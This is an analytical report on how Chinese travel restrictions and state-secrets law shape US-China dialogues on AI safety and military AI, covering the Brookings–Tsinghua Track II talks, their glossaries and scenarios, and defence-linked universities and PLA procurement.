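Manus is an AI company that started in China and relocated to Singapore. In December 2025 the American technology company Meta moved to buy it for $2 billion, which caused a backlash in China over the loss of technology and talent. While Chinese authorities investigated the purchase, they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country, the Financial Times reported. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency blocked the deal on national security grounds. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) describes the decision as a demand that Meta unwind the deal. Manus and Meta both had their headquarters outside China, so keeping the co-founders in the country was probably one of Beijing's stronger means of pressure.

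The evidence that the affair made travel policy stricter is mixed. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the restrictions on AI staff weren't necessarily linked to Manus. But according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which summarises the September report, officials' fears of losing technology and talent had grown after the purchase. Officials were already advising researchers against trips to the United States in 2025, so the deal more likely sped up an existing policy than started one.

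In this case, Beijing worried that a team would leave for good and take its technology with it. A researcher who attends a safety workshop abroad and then returns home poses much less of that risk, but an approval rule applies to both kinds of travel.

### What the published law allows

Under Article 45 of the State Secrets Law, classified personnel need approval to leave China, and officials must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the 2010 law had the same rule. Under Article 46, people who leave classified posts must follow the rules on employment and foreign travel for a period afterwards. The 2010 version restricted only their employment, and lawmakers added travel in 2024.

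These two articles apply to people because of the posts they hold or have held, whereas the 2026 regulation applies because of what they have done. Article 4 of the regulation lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken rules on export controls or technology trade in a way that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security". It also covers people who break the law abroad and harm national security and interests. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English.

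| Rule | Whom officials can stop | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law, Article 45 | People in classified posts | While they hold the post |
| State Secrets Law, Article 46 | People who have recently left such posts | A period whose length the law does not set |
| Exit and Entry Administration Law, Article 12(5) | Anyone whose departure, in the view of a central department, may endanger national security or interests | No stated limit |
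| 2026 regulation, Article 4, on conduct abroad | People whose illegal acts abroad harmed national security and interests | Six months to three years after they return |
| 2026 regulation, Article 4, on technology | People who broke export or technology trade rules and may endanger industrial or technological security | No stated limit |

Some news reports suggested that officials could use the regulation against anyone they considered a risk to Chinese technology. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it more narrowly in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*. They point out that the regulation requires a violation, that officials can't restrict people solely because of their occupation or employer, and that it creates no new general system of exit approval.

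The text supports the lawyers but leaves officials considerable discretion. The harm only has to be possible, and the article doesn't require a court or regulator to establish the violation first. A person might also commit the violation by talking. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether "oral communications" could count as transferring controlled technology abroad, and they list AI researchers among the staff who need particular attention. Someone who explains a controlled training technique to foreign colleagues, even to show how to make a model safer, might therefore lose the right to travel.

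None of these rules clearly matches the approval requirement that Bloomberg described. Article 12(5) seems the closest fit, because a department could decide in advance that a particular engineer's departure may endanger national interests. Article 45 covers designated posts, whereas officials were reportedly choosing individuals by their importance. The 2026 regulation requires a violation and did not exist in May. Officials may instead have simply told companies to make certain employees ask permission. Song and Guan, discussing public officials, explain that breaking an employer's approval rule is generally an internal matter, while border officers enforce only formal decisions by a competent authority. An AI engineer who breaks a company's approval rule risks their job, while one subject to a formal decision will be stopped at passport control.

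The legal basis for controlling relatives' travel is even less clear. Neither Article 45 nor Article 4 mentions relatives, so officials would probably have to rely on Article 12(5) or informal pressure.

It is debatable how much the regulation adds to officials' existing powers. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Asia Times that it names one of the many situations that could endanger national security and interests, which would mean officials already had this power. The exit ban imposed on the Manus founders months earlier supports this reading. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times also calls the new rules a refinement of existing ones. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian is more worried, arguing in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect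 'national security'* (2026) that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how China applies them only once there are cases.

Under Article 6 of the regulation, officials who ban someone from leaving must tell them why in writing and explain how to challenge the decision. They don't have to do this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Bans on technology grounds concern a form of security, so officials could use this exception often. ChinaTechNews reports that people under exit bans often find out only when they try to travel, so a speaker could have to drop out of a conference on the day of the flight without knowing why.

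### Who can still attend

Talks between governments seem unaffected. Five days after the regulation took effect, Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The people Bloomberg described also do not include the foreign-policy scholars and retired officers who have made up much of the Chinese side in Track II dialogues. China has, however, restricted some prominent university researchers for years.

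The new controls mainly affect founders, senior researchers and executives at AI companies. Few of them attended dialogues even before 2026, but without them a Chinese delegation might have nobody who can answer technical questions, even if it is as large as before. Junior safety researchers may be able to travel more easily than their managers, but they usually have less authority to share results.

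Officials may approve most trips to safety meetings, but the approval requirement could still change what happens there. Researchers who want permission for future trips have a reason to say little, and their foreign counterparts may assume that anyone allowed to attend is speaking for the state. Approval to travel also does not permit a researcher to disclose anything. If approval takes weeks, researchers may be unable to accept late invitations.

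Article 3 of the regulation requires travellers to state their purpose truthfully and lets immigration officers demand documents and electronic data to check it. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. If an organiser describes a workshop on AI-assisted cyberattacks as a general technology forum to spare a guest trouble, the guest could be turned back at the airport.

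Over time, the controls may also change who takes part in dialogues. Bloomberg suggested that engineers with global ambitions may now choose to leave China earlier in their careers. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, warns scientists abroad that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave. If many of them heed that warning, dialogues will have fewer Chinese participants who know laboratories both in China and abroad.

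### Meeting in China or online

Chinese AI specialists don't need exit approval to attend a meeting in China, which gives organisers a reason to hold dialogues there. The Track 1.5 dialogue of August 2026 took place in Beijing, but one meeting doesn't show that the travel controls are moving dialogues to China, because organisers have many other reasons to choose Beijing.

Meeting in China also shifts some of the travel risk to the foreign guests. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export control information, notes that foreigners who break Chinese export control rules might also be barred from leaving China. Chong cites the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The US government says the detention was improper, and China says the analyst was suspected of breaking its laws. A foreign expert who plans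 to ask detailed questions about Chinese models may well hesitate after such a case.

Video calls remove the need to travel, but the rules on what people may share still apply. Song and Guan list conversation, remote access and cloud storage as possible ways of exporting controlled technology. Participants may also be less frank on a call that either government could be recording.

### Has anyone been refused?

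The May report does not name any specialist whom officials refused permission to travel, or mention safety dialogues or academic conferences. In the clearest cases, those of the Manus co-founders, the authorities stopped them from leaving the country because of the sale of a company. These reports therefore do not show that China has kept safety researchers away from international meetings.

The available evidence doesn't show whether the controls have kept researchers from attending AI safety meetings. China doesn't publicise exit bans, and the people who described the new controls to Bloomberg would speak only anonymously. A researcher who has been refused permission to travel can tell the organisers that a deadline came up at work, and they will probably never learn the real reason.

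## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI in national security

The new travel controls probably make little difference to the longest-running unofficial dialogue on military AI, because most of its Chinese members are scholars or retired officers. Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, have held 14 rounds since October 2019. Military secrecy, which China governs with separate rules, could easily have left the two teams with nothing to discuss. They have kept going by discussing definitions, hypothetical crises and uses of AI that everyone should avoid, and have largely left aside the weapons that either side actually has.

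### How the talks began

Xiao Qian of CISS recalled in a Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), that Brookings proposed a bilateral dialogue after a session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a conference Tsinghua held in July 2019. According to Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American team, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese one. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes three meetings, each a day long, the first in Beijing.

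Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, gave two reasons for it. One was the danger of an arms race. If neither government knew what the other was building, each might prepare for the worst, and they could end up in a war that neither wanted. The other was that with nuclear weapons, the leading powers had worked out norms between themselves and other countries had adopted them later.

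Later rounds took place in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. CISS (2025) reported more than 30 members at a round in Dubai in November 2025, and CISS (2026) reported more than 40 in Munich three months later. Chinese secrecy law still binds the Chinese members when they meet in a third country.

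Meserole credits private dinners and a rule against publicity with building trust. He recalled that a few years passed before the teams published anything, although Fu and Allen were writing about the talks by December 2020. He also thought highly of a simpler practice, in which each side wrote memos before the early rounds on how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts don't understand these failures, they may expect China to field unsafe weapons quickly and feel pressure to do the same. A competent memo demonstrates that understanding and so removes this reason to rush. It can also draw entirely on published research, so it doesn't need to mention a failure in any real weapon.

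### Who sits on the Chinese side

CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 team members. Two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University, and most of the others study international relations, security or law. One runs a human-computer interaction laboratory, but none is listed as working for an AI company. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", without explanation. They may be serving officials, or they may not want colleagues or foreign governments to know that they attend.

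Xiao said the Chinese side draws on nearly 30 experts, who meet separately between rounds and do not all attend the dialogue. Some are closer to current military research than the delegation list suggests. The group that wrote the Chinese glossary included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces.

CISS also has official relationships to protect, since it does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. The Americans have government connections too. Colin Kahl, who now leads their team, was the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden.

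Many of the Chinese members, then, could plausibly have failed to describe a current weapon because they did not know about one, and even a retired colonel's knowledge may be out of date.

### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they were using the same words for different things. A working group on terminology first met by video in August 2023 (CISS 2023). A year later, the Americans and the Chinese each published a glossary with their own definitions, though people often speak of the two as a single shared glossary. Brookings explained that the teams wanted to compare what each government's agencies had already published, rather than look for the lowest common denominator.

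Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) differ on some of the most important terms:

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | Two classes. "Unacceptable" weapons are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human prediction. "Acceptable" ones stay under human control |
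| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon | Humans confirm critical steps, such as the choice of target and the strike itself |
| Transparency | How much information about a system is available to the people who deal with it | How well humans can understand a system's data, decisions and operation, provided that openness does not harm national interests |

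The first difference could easily mislead a negotiator. A drone that picks its own targets but obeys a recall signal is an autonomous weapon to the Americans, but it falls outside the Chinese "unacceptable" class because an operator can stop it. Two governments could therefore both promise to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and continue to build quite different weapons from each other.

The Chinese entry on transparency comes closest to the subject of secrecy. Unlike the American entry, it includes an exception for national interests in its definition. The Pentagon also withholds information on security grounds, so the two countries may differ less in what they withhold than in how openly they state the exception in their principles.

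Definitions are safe to discuss because they are already in print, and a member can point to the source if anyone at home asks. The Chinese group took many of its entries from a 2011 military dictionary, a military encyclopaedia, national technical standards and a paper that China submitted to the United Nations. The group also said where no official definition existed. American readers can learn something useful about Chinese doctrine from its description of "meaningful human control" as a scholars' concept rather than an official military term.

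Reliance on published sources also limits the glossaries. They show how each side's institutions describe military AI, but a dictionary from 2011 can't show what the Chinese armed forces have built since.

Dong Ting of CISS, who joined through the terminology group, values the disagreements more than the agreements because the disagreements show where the two sides see different risks. The teams have since moved on to the dangers of AI more generally. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) says that the teams proposed 20 risk terms at the Munich round of February 2025 and each defined nine of them. The American list now covers "loss of control", meaning that humans can no longer direct or oversee a system. Participants also discussed that term at the two most recent rounds.

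### Invented countries

The teams also work through made-up crises, because a definition doesn't show how a crisis would unfold. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who wrote many of the scenarios, said they began as short hypotheticals meant to get people away from their scripts. Some involved the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon or a flood of disinformation. The first batch included nuclear weapons, and she was surprised that both sides were ready to talk about them. Once the teams could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side.

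Schneider deliberately left it unclear which country had caused the accident. An invented country has no secrets, so a player can say what its commanders should do without describing how Chinese or American commanders would behave. The device has become common. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) describes a similar exercise with European experts, in which a military AI system misidentifies a civilian ship.

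Hypothetical scenarios can still reveal sensitive information. A retired officer who explains how a commander would probably react may unintentionally draw on real plans. Schneider also noticed that each side's choice of scenarios showed what it feared most. The teams regard this as a benefit, but a strict secrecy officer might not.

An American account of another dialogue suggests a limit to the method. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, from May 2024, doesn't say that Brookings or Tsinghua organised the meeting, but some of the methods were the same. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" to kill the other country's pilot. A former senior US official who took part said the players soon realised that, in a tense relationship, nobody would believe it was an accident. To be believed, a country would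 need to have shown beforehand how it tested the weapon and built in safeguards.

Through the invented case, the players had reached the real information that they couldn't exchange. They responded by working on common standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents, which at least doesn't require anyone to share the results. They also argued about acceptable error rates. One Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75%, perhaps as a joke, and the Americans were appalled. People can discuss what error rate they would tolerate without revealing the error rate of a real weapon, which any armed force would want to keep secret.

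### Limits on use

From the first rounds, the teams also discussed what armed forces should never do with AI. The South China Morning Post reported that the talks covered which targets and data should be off-limits to AI weapons. By April 2024, the teams had agreed that humans should oversee AI-enabled weapons and that any use of these weapons should follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

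Rules like these apply to every weapon, so a participant can support one without saying which weapons exist. But without that information, it is hard to know whether anyone follows the rule. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese member who studies cybersecurity, pointed out that governments spent years on norms for cyberspace, could not verify compliance, and ended up accusing each other of breaking them.

Members of both teams took up this problem in a joint paper, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In it, Sisson divides a crisis into the initial failure or decision, the action that follows, its effects and the response. She offers three ways to choose which dangers to tackle first: by probability and seriousness, by the number of scenarios that could lead to them, or by how soon the technology will be ready. Her method deliberately focuses on concepts and values instead of descriptions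 of real or imagined events, because she finds existing discussions either too technical for policymakers or too vague. She doesn't mention secrecy, but because the method doesn't require real cases, it also suits people who can't discuss them.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao of CISS replies that nobody can calculate the probabilities without better data on real failures of military AI. Sun adds that the human "in the loop" often gives only formal approval, so governments should be able to prove that the control is genuine. Proving this would mean showing outsiders how a real system works. Kahl warns that this much openness could expose weaknesses and help spies, and suggests that the two countries instead exchange their principles and documented processes for testing weapons, "(not code)".

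Xiao wants each side to define the sensitive areas where cooperation is impossible and then stop enlarging them. This would ease the problems caused by secrecy as well as rivalry, because scientists would know which subjects to avoid. However, the list itself might reveal what a government is worried about.

The two countries have also published different amounts of policy on military AI. Schneider said in January 2025 that the United States had already issued and publicly discussed its policies, while the Americans were still waiting for similar documents from China. A later collection of essays by the Chinese team partly supports her. In it, Qi Haotian of Peking University cites a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. For China, Qi cites public position papers and diplomatic initiatives, which set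 out principles but give much less detail on who approves a weapon. An American in the dialogue can therefore explain the Pentagon's procedure from a published text, while a Chinese colleague may have no equivalent.

### The statement on nuclear weapons

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reported seven months earlier that they agreed on this.

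Kahl said the dialogue's members were proud to see the presidents endorse a principle they had agreed on. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the talks, went further and attributed the progress on nuclear weapons to the publication of the glossary. The dates don't support that claim very well, because the teams announced their understanding in April and published the glossaries in August.

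MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give a more modest account of the statement. They argue that each government already thought it wise, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control, that neither made its policy depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only when and in what setting to say so. They don't quote anyone who took part in those negotiations, so this is an interpretation. It is plausible, because a promise that required either side to give up a weapon it wanted would probably have taken longer and needed some means of checking.

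If they are right, the dialogue didn't change nuclear policy in either country. It could still have helped by showing officials that the other side would accept the wording. A participant in the Thailand talks said that former officials tell their old colleagues what they heard "over a beer" and hope that the Chinese do the same. The participant also doubted that, without earlier unofficial talks, AI would have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. People who give their time to such meetings have a reason to think well of them. The sequence of events fits this account, but it would have been the same if the governments had reached the idea on their own.

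Neither president had to disclose anything to make the statement. It contains no information about where AI already helps with early warning, intelligence or targeting, and it gives neither side a way to check the other. In the Chinese team's essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Qi explains that this matters because AI is spreading through many parts of the systems on which leaders rely, so human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons deals with only one of the risks. A president could make the final decision personally and still act on a false warning from a machine.

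Sun writes in the same collection that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants experts to identify the risks at each step of a nuclear decision. But he says nuclear forces are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and advises the two governments to deepen their agreement on principles before attempting technical cooperation on military matters. Qi is slightly more hopeful and thinks the governments might eventually share some of their testing practices.

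### What they said in Geneva

In June 2026, Xiao and R. David Edelman, a former US official on the American team, appeared together at a United Nations conference in Geneva on AI, security and ethics. In a conversation that Brookings published afterwards, Edelman said that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust, and that the wider political relationship has always been one of its main difficulties. Ryan Hass of Brookings added that some meetings seem to achieve nothing while others suddenly achieve a good deal.

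Edelman had heard Chinese counterparts express real concern that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. Both teams can discuss this danger fairly easily, since neither government would be the attacker. He was also struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than the government could follow, an admission he was used to hearing in Washington.

CISS (2026) summarised Xiao's keynote as stressing scholarly exchange and mutual understanding. Earlier in the week, Xiao had used Chinese policy documents and official positions to present China's understanding of key terms at a UN consultation. China's disarmament ambassador also briefed the delegation on the government's positions and encouraged its academic work. Chinese members may still express their own views, but these official ties make it hard for an American participant to tell a personal opinion from a government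 line. The Americans in the Thailand talks had official contacts too. They met Pentagon officials before their trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

Edelman was talking about trust between the governments, so his remark does not contradict Xiao and Meserole, who both said in 2025 that the dialogue had built trust. They were referring to the experts who took part.

### What participants say about candour

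Nobody appears to have measured how secrecy law affects these talks, so the evidence is limited to participants' accounts. The most direct Chinese account is Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which argues that experts need online platforms or meetings in third countries where they can disagree openly without "unintended political, regulatory, or reputational consequences" for themselves or their employers, and without fear that taking part will make future travel harder.

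Xiao doesn't say which government causes these fears. The article appeared in September 2026, a few weeks after China published its new rules on leaving the country, and the words could refer to Chinese secrecy and exit controls, but they fit American visa checks and suspicion of people with Chinese contacts just as well. Xiao was writing about researchers from both countries and may have chosen wording that covers both governments.

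Chinese members usually mention politics when they explain why progress is difficult. Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions sometimes made the dialogue harder. Sun cites the sensitivity of nuclear forces, the difficulty of verification and a lack of strategic trust as reasons for caution about military transparency.

The former official in the Thailand talks gave a different explanation. In that person's experience, Chinese participants prefer to start with broad principles, and they moved on to practical detail after the exercises showed them that principles alone would not prevent a crisis. If so, habit explains part of their earlier reticence, because an exercise could not have removed a legal prohibition. However, the participants discussed how to test weapons in general, not how particular Chinese weapons had performed.

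The same official assumed that someone at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster. Chinese participants may be less comfortable with this if they suspect the report will also cover what they said.

The January 2025 webinar gives a small example of how willingness to talk varies with the subject. Asked why Chinese experts were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas), the Chinese panellists answered at length and openly disagreed with one another. Then a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to the military use of AI compared. At first nobody answered. "Crickets," said Schneider, who pointed out that no one there could speak for either country's armed forces and then described American policy.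 No Chinese panellist added anything before the moderator moved on. The silence may mean little, since time was short and the Americans had hesitated too, but Chinese scholars had much less published policy to draw on than the Americans did.

In these accounts, no member of either team describes a Chinese participant refusing to answer because of a secrecy rule. This is only weak evidence that the rules don't matter, because a Chinese participant who wants to attend the next round has little reason to say publicly which questions were off limits, and the Americans have little reason to embarrass someone they hope to meet again.

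## Defence-linked universities and military AI

Scholars of foreign policy and law make up most of the Chinese team in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, but engineers at universities and research institutes do much of the technical work on Chinese military AI. Many of these institutions also do civilian research, so a scientist at one of them may be free to discuss part of a project abroad but risk prison for discussing the rest.

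### Which universities have defence ties

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a military academy that reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

Seven other universities, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, fall somewhere between civilian universities and military academies and have worked with the arms industry for decades. Beijing has two of them, Beihang University and Beijing Institute of Technology, and Harbin has another two, Harbin Engineering University and Harbin Institute of Technology. The others are Nanjing University of Science and Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, and Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. All seven answer to the industry ministry, which funds them and has a say in who runs them (Murphy 2024, *The Seven Sons of National Defense*). The ministry also regulates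 software and telecommunications and oversees the defence industry.

Many ordinary universities do secret work too. Article 41 of the State Secrets Law requires organisations to have secrecy credentials to do classified weapons research, and Murphy reports that more than 150 universities have them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker* lists Harbin Institute of Technology as having top-secret credentials and Peking University as having secret-level credentials.

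Tsinghua University, the home of CISS, keeps the files of its defence projects in a dedicated store. Under rules it revised in June 2025, even staff need signatures from the project leader and the department's head of secrecy to read a file, and they may not photograph it (Tsinghua University, 2025). According to an opinion article in ThePrint, Tsinghua has at least eight defence laboratories, one of which works on air-to-air missiles. Foreign experts who attend CISS's dialogues are therefore dealing with a university that does classified research, even if the people they meet have no part in it.

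The research-security group CRSI (2026) studied American work with China's designated defence laboratories. It concedes that separating these from other laboratories that do defence research may be "a semantic exercise".

### Who decides what is secret

For most subjects, the national secrecy administration draws up the lists of secret matters, alone or with the relevant ministry. Article 15 of the State Secrets Law gives this job to the Central Military Commission for military affairs. Under Article 63, the commission also writes the detailed secrecy rules for the armed forces and the armed police. The military therefore decides what counts as secret for a professor at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and how to protect it, and a civilian science department probably couldn't clear the professor's talk.

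Defence scientists at universities outside the armed forces work under separate rules. Article 41 of the 2015 provisions on scientific secrecy leaves secrecy in defence science to the departments responsible for that field. The rules on graduate students at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, for example, cite a secrecy standard for organisations that develop weapons and a notice on job changes and foreign travel by classified staff in the defence industry.

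Some of the safeguards in the 2015 provisions may not apply to this work. But one of them, the ban on classifying information that is already lawfully public, also appears in the 2025 classification rules, which are not limited to civilian science. A published paper should therefore be safe to discuss, whoever paid for the research.

The rules also allow a scientific result to be public while its military use is secret. Article 19 of the 2015 provisions lists the classified applications of a scientific result among the core information that needs protection. Because of Article 41, this clause may not govern a weapons project directly, but the 2025 rules have a similar effect. Article 31 of those rules requires an organisation to identify and mark the secret points of a classified research project wherever it can separate them from the rest.

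Universities and journals have built procedures around this division. At Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a student can apply to have a thesis classified only if the secret content cannot be removed. The *Journal of Radars*, whose field has military uses, provides a form on which the secrecy office of the first author's employer certifies that the paper's text, figures, data, algorithms and publicity material contain no secrets.

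In 2015, Nanchang Hangkong University added a fourth tier, "internal control", below the three national secrecy grades. It covers defence projects that may involve state secrets but have no grade, and projects that affect the university's own interests. Staff manage these projects much like classified ones and keep the core content off computers connected to the internet. A researcher could therefore get in trouble with the university for describing a project that has no secrecy grade. The rule is old and comes from a single university, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

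### What one scientist can discuss

Suppose a professor at Beihang has invented and published a method for flagging uncertain answers from image-recognition software. A hospital is testing the method on scans, and a defence company is paying the professor's group to adapt it for a drone. At a safety workshop, a foreign colleague asks how well the method works.

| Part of the work | Can the professor discuss it abroad? |
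|---|---|
| The published method and its scores on public test images | Yes, because it is already public |
| Unpublished results from the hospital | Only with the university's consent, and after a secrecy review if the professor holds a classified post. Rules on health data may also apply |
| Who wants the method for a drone | No, if this is one of the project's secret points. Otherwise the contract may still forbid it |
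| How often the drone version picks the wrong target | Almost certainly not |
| How armed forces in general should test such software | Usually, if the professor relies on published sources |

The answer about wrong targets is probably the most useful for safety, because software often fails in the field in ways it didn't in the laboratory. The professor might try to share what the group learned without revealing anything secret. If the drone tests show that the software becomes overconfident in fog, for example, the group could look for the same fault in ordinary photographs and publish that. Article 29 of the 2025 rules gives this some support, because work that arises from a classified project should not inherit its classification unless it summarises, compiles or elaborates on the secret content. But the professor would have known to look for the fault only because of the drone tests,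 so a strict secrecy office could call the new paper an elaboration.

Travel controls apply to people, unlike secrecy grades, which apply to information. If the drone contract puts the professor in a classified post, the professor needs approval to leave China even to give a talk about hospital scans. Under Nanchang Hangkong University's 2016 rules, the restrictions continue for at least one, two or three years after a person leaves classified work, depending on how sensitive the post was. A scientist who leaves weapons research for civilian AI safety could therefore miss foreign meetings for several years.

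The professor could send a student instead, who would probably find it easier to travel but might know much less. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics tries to keep graduate students away from the secret points of classified projects because the students will soon leave for other jobs. It generally doesn't let master's students do classified work, and it bans foreign students from secret research. When a student from such a laboratory can't answer a question about military uses, it is quite likely because they don't know.

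### What outsiders can learn from public documents

Foreign researchers know a fair amount about Chinese military AI without help from Chinese scientists, because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) does some of its procurement publicly.

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used keyword searches and language models to find 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, though state-owned firms won the largest contracts.

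The Seven Sons won 114 of the contracts, led by Northwestern Polytechnical University with 33. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. Among universities with weaker formal ties to the military, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 and Tsinghua seven, including one for software that generates fake targets to test drones. Beijing Jiaotong University also won seven, one of them for a tool to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method of training neural networks by trial and error. Civilian safety researchers work on the same problem, so the researchers whom organisers of a safety workshop would most like to invite may be working under PLA contracts.

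A companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI to merge data from many sensors, find American ships and submarines, make and detect deepfakes, and predict political unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. The PLA was particularly interested in decision-support systems, which advise commanders on matters such as targets, and hopes they will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

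Both studies leave out classified purchases, which presumably include the most important ones. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, so many of the projects were probably experiments. A request also doesn't show that anyone built the system or that it worked. The contracts with a stated value total only about $535 million, a tiny share of Chinese military spending.

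CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from April 2026, describes procurement documents in which the PLA seeks to deploy language models from some of China's leading AI companies. A company scientist who takes part in a dialogue on frontier AI and seems to have a purely civilian job may therefore work on a model that the armed forces also use.

Chinese defence experts also discuss their problems in print. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of these writers worried that China was behind the United States in developing and fielding military AI. Secrecy evidently doesn't stop officers from publishing fairly unflattering views of the PLA's general progress. A Chinese participant abroad could safely cite these articles, though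 a foreign audience might take more notice of the admission than the journals' readers did.

Scientific papers are a less direct source. Murphy analysed English-language papers from the Seven Sons between 2013 and 2022 and found that the universities published heavily in electrical engineering and computer science, and that their leading foreign partner was the United States. The number of joint papers with Americans rose for six years and began to fall in 2019. The analysis doesn't cover papers in Chinese or any research that secrecy kept from being published.

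### A shrinking window

Probasco and colleagues read procurement requests that are no longer online, and they don't cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check the findings. If the PLA named a university as a contract winner in 2023 and the notice has since disappeared, a Chinese scientist who repeats the fact should be protected because it was once lawfully public. But confirming it to foreigners would restore information that someone in China apparently wanted to remove. Most scientists would sensibly decline to comment, even if the foreigner asking had a copy of the notice.

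Beijing has also tightened control of what people post about the armed forces. Jiang (2025), in *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled*, reports that ten departments jointly issued a 30-article set of rules on military information online, which took effect in March 2025. Hope (2025), in *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead*, suggests that recent leaks of sensitive information may be one motive. An analyst in Taipei told CNN (2025) that the rules might partly be a response to foreign researchers who work from open sources, but that the PLA's official media still publish a great deal. If so, more of what outsiders see will be material the PLA has chosen to publish.

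### China's official positions

Diplomatic statements are the safest material for a Chinese participant. In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. In it, China called for human control and respect for the laws of war, and urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. China also endorsed the call to action from the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" from the second, in Seoul in 2024.

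Such statements don't necessarily conflict with the procurement requests, since software that recommends a target can still leave the decision to an officer, though a foreign expert who has read the requests may find the statements evasive. It is hard to tell from either the diplomatic papers or the procurement requests how much the officer really decides when the software is fast and usually right. Engineers who have watched officers use the software might know, but they are also the people most likely to hold classified posts.

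### Whether to invite them

Foreign hosts have two reasons to exclude defence-linked scientists from AI safety dialogues. The scientists may be unable to say much about their most relevant work, and they may take home ideas that help the PLA. Secrecy makes the exchange unequal, because a Western academic who describes an unpublished way to make AI more reliable may hear only published findings in return.

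But leaving out defence-linked universities removes many of the people who understand how military AI fails. Two NUDT professors helped write the Chinese glossary for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which suggests that military scientists can contribute when the task relies on published sources. Probasco and colleagues, who see the PLA's plans as a serious threat, still recommend that Washington pursue talks with China on the responsible use of decision-support systems. Without engineers, such talks would have trouble getting beyond principles to the technical standards that Probasco and colleagues hope for.

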